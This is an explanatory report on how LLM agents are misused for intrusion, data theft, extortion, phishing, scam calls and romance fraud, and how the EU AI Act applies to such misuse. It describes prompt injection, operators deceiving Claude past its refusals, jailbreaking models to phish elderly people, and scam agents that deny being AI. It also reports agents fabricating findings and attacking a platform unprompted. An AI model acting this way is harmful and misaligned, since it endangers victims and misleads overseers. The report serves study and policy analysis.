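# Misuse of LLM agents for cyberattacks, fraud and other malicious tasks, and the duties it engages under the EU AI Act

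## LLM agents, three ways they cause harm, and the structure of the AI Act

The misuse of LLM agents is the deliberate use of self-directing AI systems to attack, cheat or harass people. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent uses such a model to plan and carry out a sequence of actions with software tools, with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. Criminals and state-backed groups use them to break into networks, steal data, defraud people and run influence campaigns. Criminal law deals with the attackers, while in the European Union the duties of the companies that build and supply such systems come mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Lawmakers wrote the Act before agents came into wide use and amended it in July 2026.

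### What an LLM agent is

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the field, describe an agent as a system that works in a loop:

1. A person gives the system a high-level goal.
2. The system splits the goal into smaller tasks.
3. It acts, by calling software tools, other agents or outside services.
4. It reads what came back and changes its plan.
5. It goes round again until it reaches the goal or hits a stopping condition.

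People check on an LLM agent much less often than it acts. The language model plans and chooses each action. Tools let it search the web, run code, and open or change files. Memory holds the state of the current task and, in some systems, notes from earlier ones. Larger systems add an orchestrator, which assigns tasks to several agents and collects their results. Syed and colleagues do not count a model that only answers a single prompt as an agent, however long it reasons first, because it takes no action outside the conversation.

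A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot what to charge for a drink can ignore the answer, but an agent sets the price itself and may sell the drink before anyone checks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It noticed demand for speciality drinks, found suitable products and adjusted its orders. It also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5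 and ordered live fish.

Definitions differ on how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes systems ranging from those that require a person to confirm every action to those that carry out many steps fully autonomously. Under the definition of Syed and colleagues, a system that always required confirmation would not count as an agent. This difference matters little for the study of misuse, where the important factor is how much of the work the agent does. An attacker who approves each step may still have handed most of the work to the agent.

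### Misuse, hijacking and unprompted harm

Agents cause harm in three ways:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately sets an agent to a harmful task. A thief, for example, orders an agent to break into a company's network and copy its customer records.
- **Hijacking:** an outsider takes over an agent that someone else runs for a legitimate purpose. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, say, and an office assistant that reads the page sends the attacker its owner's files.
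- **Unprompted harmful action:** an agent does harm that nobody instructed it to do. An agent with orders to clear out old files deletes live ones because their names contain the word "old".

Hijacking is possible because language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are reading. Agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records, any of which can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a test by Zhan and colleagues, who ran 1,054 cases against 30 agents. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the planted instruction in roughly one case in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents, but they still have the same underlying weakness.

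This report covers misuse, which differs from the other kinds of harm in that the person instructing the agent wants the harm to happen. This matters for regulation because instructions for use and staff training do not stop such a person. Prevention therefore falls largely to whoever supplies the model or the agent, through safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access). By contrast, a company whose agent is hijacked is a victim, and it can reduce the danger by restricting what the agent may read and do. The categories overlap in practice, for instance when an attacker's own agent hijacks a victim's.

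The malicious tasks that people give to agents include:

- intrusion, meaning entry into a computer or network without permission;
- data theft;
- extortion, often under the threat of publishing stolen data;
- fraud;
- impersonation of a real person or organisation, in text, voice or video;
- influence campaigns, in which the operators hide who they are and push a political or social message;
- harassment, including the making of sexual images of real people without their consent;
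- help with weapons, above all chemical and biological ones.

One attack can involve several of these. A gang that breaks into a hospital's network may copy the patient files and then demand money not to release them.

### Models, systems and the roles around them

The AI Act grew out of EU product safety law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. An American developer with European customers therefore has duties under the Act.

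Five definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act matter most here. The wording below follows the European Commission's online copy, *Article 3*.

An **AI system** is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". It may adapt after release, and its objectives may be explicit or implicit.

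A **general-purpose AI (GPAI) model** is a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

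A **provider** develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

A system's **intended purpose** is the use its provider intends for it, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

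Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm builds a customer-service agent on it, and a retailer puts the agent on its website. The laboratory is the provider of a GPAI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the retailer is that system's deployer. Nannini and colleagues stress that the law regulates both the model and the system in such an agent, with different duties for each. A laboratory that builds and runs an agent on its own model holds all three roles.

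The AI Act's definition of a deployer does not require a lawful aim, so a criminal gang that runs an agent for profit seems to meet it. It is less clear from the wording whether a lone harasser acting out of spite does. Someone who builds an agent for their own attacks might also count as a provider, since "putting into service" covers a first supply "for own use in the Union". These labels have little practical effect on people who are already breaking the criminal law and hiding their identity, and the companies whose models and agents they use are much easier to find.

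If a firm sells a coding agent for writing business software, that remains the agent's intended purpose even if a customer uses it to attack a bank. The Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can cover such an attack, but it also covers innocent mistakes. It means any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

### The four main sets of rules

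**Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans certain uses of AI. The bans relevant to agents cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The manipulation ban applies only when four elements are all present. The 2026 amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

**High-risk systems** carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education or the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions about their orders generally is not.

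**Transparency duties.** Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and that others can detect AI-generated content as such. Deployers must disclose certain artificial content, such as deepfakes. These duties are relevant to impersonation and influence campaigns, although impostors have a strong incentive to ignore them.

**GPAI duties** apply to providers of models, regardless of what any later product is for. All providers of GPAI models have some duties, such as documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the dangers their models create, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 operations.

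Many systems fall under none of these headings. According to its FAQ, the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all. That estimate predates LLM agents, but an agent with an ordinary commercial purpose can still be useful to an attacker without being high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. This is because the Act's high-risk list is based on intended purposes, and ordinary suppliers don't declare criminal ones. The systemic-risk rules are based on what a model can do, so an attacker's likely use of a general tool matters more under them than anywhere else in the Act.

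### When each part applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed several dates. It mainly postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and the national authorities that member states had to set up were late. The rules for the eight sensitive areas moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products moved by a year to August 2028. Guides and papers from before July 2026 may still give the old dates.

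The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives most of the dates now in force:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the prohibitions, transparency rules and GPAI duties |
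| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; deadline for older systems to mark synthetic content |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The entry for older GPAI models comes from the Commission's FAQ. Model providers also had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, an online copy of the provision on dates, the GPAI chapter applied from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the article on those fines. Article 101 applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

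As of December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the GPAI duties for newer models apply, but the high-risk rules do not. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when those rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is hard to guess how long the exemption will last for agents. A supplier that replaces the underlying model every few months may struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same.

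### The Commission's answer on agents

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission gives its view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its public help desk. It says that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". According to the Commission, an agent typically contains at least a GPAI model, and typically also counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefact.

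The ordinary rules therefore apply. The Commission highlights the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, and adds that complying with them may require designing safeguards into an agent. A model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, and providers of models with systemic risk must consider agentic use in their risk management.

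A help-desk entry is not binding law, and the Commission calls its own considerations on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical work on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Digital Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a new annex that lists the types of system a certification body may apply to assess. The annex puts it under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", although the same list has a code for systems based on GPAI models, and the Commission considers most agents to be such systems. This listing creates no duties for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

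Lawyers mostly accept that the Act's definitions cover LLM agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition of an AI system. They regard the absence of a special category for agents as deliberate, since a functional definition does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems but doubt that this settles much, because they read the Act as assuming that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that distinct actors hold distinct roles. Misuse weakens all three assumptions. For example, after a provider tests a model with certain tools, an attacker can connect it to others that the provider never tried.

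## Break-ins, data theft and extortion carried out with agents

Attackers who use LLM agents go through the same stages as attackers who don't:

1. **Finding targets.** They choose organisations and look for the computers and services that each one exposes to the internet. Security specialists call this reconnaissance.
2. **Getting in.** They find a weakness, such as an outdated program or a password that nobody changed, and use it to enter. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a weakness.
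3. **Moving through the network.** From the first machine they collect passwords and digital keys, known together as credentials, and use them to reach more valuable systems.
4. **Taking data.** They search for whatever is worth having and copy it out.
5. **Demanding money.** Criminals threaten to publish what they took. Spies usually leave this stage out, since they want to stay unnoticed.

Most of the evidence on how attackers use agents for break-ins, data theft and extortion comes from five cases made public between August 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic reported two, and Google, the security company Trend Micro and the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported one each. All four companies sell AI models or protection against attacks, so they gain from public attention to the subject, and outsiders have seen little of the underlying evidence.

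### The division of work between agents and people

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on an operation that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. After human operators entered a target, Claude examined several organisations at once, kept a separate record of each, and catalogued hundreds of services without further guidance. TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business security division, reported in July that other state-backed groups were also handing reconnaissance to AI. Some groups use language models for reconnaissance only as research assistants. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, an Iran-backed group used Google's Gemini and other models to find email addresses and translate material, and a China-linked group used them to profile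 valuable targets.

Claude also did most of the breaking in, looking for weaknesses, writing exploits and testing them. In one sequence Anthropic describes, this took Claude one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

AI can also help attackers find weaknesses that nobody knew about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), a recurring report on how criminals and states use AI, covered AI-assisted break-ins. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Google had for the first time caught a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit targets a weakness that has no fix yet. The group planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped the campaign.

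The attackers in the cases below got in by more ordinary means. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026), a study of attacks on Japan, found that attackers still came in through outdated systems open to the internet and through configuration mistakes.

Once inside a network, Claude needed a person's permission before using stolen credentials to go further. It then worked out by itself which credentials opened which systems. People also authorised access to the most sensitive systems.

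Claude acted most autonomously when collecting and analysing data. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted records, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of such a theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes, mainly to approve what to take. Across Anthropic's two examples, people accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time. These figures exclude the time spent choosing victims and building the attack system.

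Claude kept written records throughout, so the operators could resume after a break without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams, which stayed in the networks after the first team had the intelligence it wanted.

There is much less evidence on how agents help attackers demand money. It comes mainly from the 2025 extortion campaign, in which Claude drafted the ransom notes and read victims' financial records to work out how much to ask for.

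### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings that November. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

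The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs for security testing, and the attackers' own engineering went mainly into connecting them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person to type. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. People did the rest, mostly by starting campaigns and approving the next step at a few decision points. Anthropic doesn't explain whether or how it counted the work of building the framework.

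Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators deceived it about the purpose of the work for long enough to begin the campaign. The sustained volume of activity exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities. It also improved the classifiers (automatic filters) used to detect cyberattacks in its traffic.

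### Doubts about the espionage report

The report met with immediate scepticism. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an incident-database entry with machine-written summaries of press coverage, notes that some experts were unconvinced and some details were disputed.

Critics objected most to the lack of evidence that outsiders could check in Anthropic's report. Security companies that expose a hacking group normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the group used, so that other organisations can search their networks for them. Anthropic published none. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The closest Anthropic has come to answering this is to say that it shared information with the authorities,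 industry partners and affected organisations. This would help the victims, but everyone else still has no way to verify the account.

In its first public summary, Anthropic put the attack at thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person couldn't work that fast by hand, but ordinary automated scanners have been faster for decades, so speed alone doesn't show that a language model was making the decisions. Anthropic has better evidence in the content of Claude's sessions, which outsiders can't read.

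Other critics saw little new in the operation because it used well-known tools and succeeded against only a few of its targets. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but argues that this makes the case more worrying, because a group that can get results by coordinating common tools doesn't need to invent anything, and less skilled groups could copy the approach.

Anthropic's general account became more believable in 2026, when TrendAI examined attackers' own servers and found agents organised in much the same way, with tasks divided among them and reports at the end. That finding can't confirm the 80 to 90% estimate, the number of victims or the attribution to China, which still depend on Anthropic.

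### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic described an earlier case in a threat intelligence report published on 27 August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

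Claude took part in every stage. It searched for targets, collected credentials, and helped to enter networks and choose which data to take. It also wrote the ransom notes that appeared on victims' screens. Ransomware gangs often divide these jobs among several people, with some specialising in break-ins and others in negotiation.

Anthropic compares the espionage campaign with the extortion campaign it identified in June 2025. It writes that the extortion campaign began with access through compromised remote connections and that people "remained very much in the loop", but it gives no percentage to compare with the 80 to 90% figure for the espionage campaign. The difference in human involvement is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how fast automation was advancing in general, because Anthropic's own staff judged both cases and the attackers had different aims.

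### The breach of Mexican government data

In February 2026 Gambit Security reported that an unidentified attacker had used Claude against Mexican government networks for about a month, starting in December 2025. According to Gambit, the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including material on 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and government employees' credentials. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and worked out how to automate the theft. Gambit's researchers found the attacker's conversations with Claude while searching for traces of recent attacks online.

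Mexican authorities disputed the account. The tax service said it had checked its access logs and found no sign of a breach, and the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved.

The bans support the claim that somebody used Claude for an attack, but they don't show which agencies lost data or how much. The conversations alone don't show this either, because an agent can report a success that never happened, as Claude did in the espionage campaign. The denials are also inconclusive, since an intruder who uses a real employee's credentials can look like that employee in the logs. It is safest to conclude that the attack took place but that its full extent is unproven.

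TrendAI has described a campaign that may be the same one. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, its researchers found an attacker who had used Claude against Mexican government bodies since late 2025, in an operation that covered every stage of an intrusion. The target, model and dates fit Gambit's account, though that doesn't prove that the two companies saw the same attacker. The researchers also found a second campaign, which had targeted financial organisations in Brazil since April 2026, and they attribute it to Portuguese speakers. In both campaigns, agents wrote new attack scripts as they went, so security software that looks for known tools was less likely to detect them.

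### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

On 8 September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on activity in the second quarter of the year. The report covered a mass theft of credentials that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had traced to a suspected criminal.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and assembled a group of agents there from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The attacker set the agents to scan for weaknesses and collect credentials, and they handled errors as they arose without an operator. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the agents took thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

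The six hours cover planning, building and running this credential theft, but not the original break-in, for which the published accounts give no time. Google didn't say what percentage of the work the agents did. Going by the description, the attacker found the first way in and wrote the instructions, and the agents did nearly everything after that.

The attacker's identity is unclear. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a criminal group that has repeatedly planted malicious code in widely used open-source software. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News discuss TeamPCP at length but attribute the six-hour theft to an unnamed actor.

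The harm is also hard to measure. Thousands of stolen credentials can lead to fewer break-ins, since many will be duplicates, out of date or useless without a second form of identification. A thief can still sell them in bulk or pass them to extortion groups, and the victims have little time to react. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". An attack of this kind is already over if a company's security staff don't read the alert until the next morning.

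### CyberStrikeAI and the attacks on Japan

In October 2026 TrendAI published an analysis of three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and left exposed to the internet. The servers held target lists, scripts, results and command histories, so the researchers could see how much each attacker had left to AI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) gives the details:

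| Case | Period | Part played by AI | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI | A short period in October 2026 | 44 agents followed a set workflow from reconnaissance to the final report | Tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| Human-led attack | 24 days in August and September 2026 | A language model helped a person to plan and to build tools | Stole land and business records, credentials and email data; also sought cheap access to other people's AI computing power |
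| Experienced operator | January to October 2026 | AI helped only to write tools and scripts | Ran at least six campaigns against network equipment and other exposed systems |

CyberStrikeAI is an openly available program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The attacker used it without the owners' permission. Its agents could handle every stage of an intrusion up to the removal of data, and could produce fake login pages in Japanese. The program produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of evidence. The attacker also had targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong. TrendAI doesn't know who was behind any of the three cases or which AI models the attackers used, and has no evidence that the cases share an operator.

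The number of agents emphasised in news coverage, 44, mostly reflects how the program divides its tasks. TrendAI says that the 19 organisations "were subjected to validation activity", which means that the agents checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. Some of these checks may have led to break-ins, but the figure of 19 is not a count of break-ins. In The Hacker News' account, the clearest theft came from the human-led attack, through a mapping server that still had its default password.

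According to Trend Micro, the Japanese security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found that attackers had used ARTEX, an autonomous penetration-testing system like CyberStrikeAI, against Japanese companies, and the American company CrowdStrike reported ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by mid-November a Japan-led investigation had found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October.

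TrendAI concludes that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Attackers can now try thousands of systems at once, so being small or obscure protects an organisation less than it once did. The remedies are still updates, new passwords and fewer systems open to the internet.

### Where agents failed

In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

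The evidence index in each CyberStrikeAI report may be a response to this problem, since it would let a person verify a finding without repeating the work. Checking is easier at some stages than at others. An agent can check a stolen password by trying to log in with it. An invented or exaggerated claim about a document's value to an intelligence service is harder to catch, because that value is a matter of judgement.

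Google found that a China-linked espionage group had used Gemini to design a program that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. SiliconANGLE reports that the group got no further than trying to build the program, and that Google disabled the accounts and other assets the group had used.

### How much people still do

In the September report that described the six-hour theft, Google also said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. The theft was not fully autonomous, because a person had made the first break-in and prepared the instructions.

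Two months later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published an edition subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), a news story for The Hill, reports that Google now sees AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also described agents that watch for software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs and build an attack on it, "all without human involvement". Such an attack works against anyone who has not yet installed the update.

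Google's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" therefore overstates the finding behind it. Agents complete whole stages alone, and in some attacks several in a row, but a person still starts the operation and decides its purpose. Mancini also mentions the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, but that was unprompted harm rather than misuse, because OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test without anyone having told them to.

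### How the cases came to light

Anthropic found the espionage and extortion campaigns because the attackers used its model on its own servers, where it could monitor them and close their accounts. Mandiant traced the six-hour theft by investigating the break-in. Gambit and TrendAI relied on material that attackers had left exposed.

An attacker who avoids models hosted by a provider and secures their own servers is much harder to discover. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked group, has already avoided such models. According to SiliconANGLE, the group appears to have run open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where no model provider could see them. The published cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who used well-monitored models or were careless, and they can't show how common other attackers are.

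## Fraud, impersonation and influence campaigns run with agents

Fraudsters get victims to hand over money themselves, so they don't need to break into anything. Most frauds have five steps: choosing victims, making contact, winning their trust, getting them to pay, and moving the money out of reach of banks and police. Making contact and winning trust consist almost entirely of writing and talking, which language models do well, and agents have carried out both steps in experiments and in real operations. There is much less evidence of agents taking or laundering money, which fraudsters still seem to leave to people.

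The best evidence on how the work is divided comes from romance-baiting, a scam in which the fraudster poses as a lover or friend for weeks or months, then directs the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment site. Criminal syndicates run it from compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with trafficked workers who face violence if they miss their quotas. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims, held between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, but 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

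In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the workers and ran the technical systems. Gressel and colleagues consider the work of the 87% open to automation because it mostly follows scripts. That is an estimate of what a syndicate could hand over to AI, and other divisions may have a different mix of staff.

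### Choosing victims and making contact

Workers in the compounds write to large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask whoever answers about work, family, daily routine and investing experience, and drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and fewer than 35% of the 34 interviewed in that period described trials of automation, such as having a language model vary the opening messages.

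Phishing is another way of making contact, in which the attacker poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank, to get the reader to open a link or give away a password. The clearest real case of agents doing this work is from espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its models since December 2025, describes a group that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed hacking team. The group used AI to build target lists from public information, set up the websites and servers, send the emails and watch for recipients who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Fraudsters could use agents in the same way to target bank customers.

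In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all, and a web server recorded who opened the links. Twelve people (11%) did, or about one for every 22 emails sent.

Heiding and Lermen call these twelve people "compromised", but the links only led to a page explaining the study. In a real attack, many victims would still have to enter a password or send money before they lost anything. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual. The study shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but it can't show that AI made the phishing more effective, because no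 comparison group received emails written by people. It also tested only the AI's writing, since the researchers recruited the recipients and ran the campaign themselves.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares spear phishing emails written by a language model, each tailored to one person using details from public social media, with real phishing emails. One group of participants rated the AI-written emails, and another rated real ones from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants rated the AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious.

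Personal detail may explain much of that difference. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones aroused less suspicion, with a correlation of −0.49. Seven of the ten emails rated most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. Scare messages and romantic lures from strangers did badly even when a model wrote them. The group that saw the AI-written emails also scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing. Participants only rated the emails, so the study doesn't show how many would have opened a link.

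If personal detail matters this much, researching each victim may help a fraudster more than writing well. The research also takes a person longer than the writing. Heiding and Lermen cite work from 2024 in which agents collected information about people and used it to write individual phishing emails, so the research could already be automated before most of the real cases came to light.

### Scam calls

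A scam call is harder to automate than an email because the caller has to listen and answer in real time, but researchers had working systems by 2024. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and Carvalho, 2024) describes ViKing, a voice phishing ("vishing") system built from publicly available parts. A language model generated the replies, and other software converted the victim's speech to text and the replies to speech.

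A month later Fang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, built voice agents to attempt common scams from a government list. The agents could carry out the necessary actions without human help. This result does not show how often members of the public would fall for the scams.

These experiments used models from 2024 and are now dated. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, reports that ViKing extracted sensitive information "at substantial rates" in controlled experiments. It also describes a later system, Badhe's ScamAgent, which could remember earlier parts of a conversation and split a fraudulent goal into smaller steps. According to the study, this research measured success, cost and the evasion of safeguards, but not whether people found the voices authentic.

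Companies now use voice agents for ordinary customer service, so a caller who sounds artificial and claims to be from a bank isn't necessarily suspicious. If people get used to giving account details to automated callers, a fraudster's agent won't have to pass for human.

### Building trust

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on the slowest part of a romance scam. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks, of whom four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew. The remaining 22 texted with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an LLM agent. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, limited to friendly conversation. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

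The agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%, or roughly ten people against four. The volunteers also reported more trust overall in the agent than in the human partners (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). The agent did best on emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but its small lead on reliability could have been due to chance. The volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described the conversations as "almost addictive".

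The compliance figures come from 22 people, so a few different decisions would have changed them considerably. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, have months of practice and a desperate motive to succeed. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep up a false identity for a week and win someone's trust. It is weaker evidence that an agent would outperform a professional scammer, and agreeing to try a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

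Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. Much of such a conversation looks harmless, with questions about someone's day and sympathy for their problems, even though its purpose is criminal. The models also posed as humans and denied being AI, which is relevant to the AI Act's disclosure duties for chatbots. Whether providers must treat this kind of fraud as a systemic risk is a separate legal question.

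In the compounds, workers mostly used AI to help them chat with victims. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 said they used OpenAI's ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies based on the conversation so far, then copied the results across by hand. Some syndicates were testing systems that let one worker handle several victims at once. No insider reported that an agent had completely taken over trust-building. Syndicates still relied on people mainly because trafficked workers cost less than access to a model.

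In early 2026, OpenAI found a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). Its operators wrote some prompts themselves and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. OpenAI considered this mix of manual and automated work unusual and banned the accounts.

Anthropic's September report describes a far more automated operation. A network of fake dating apps, with at least ten brand names, used Claude to hold conversations under thousands of invented identities at once. The system took each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other components generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. When a user needed to see someone on live video, a person appeared, or the system played a recording if nobody was available.

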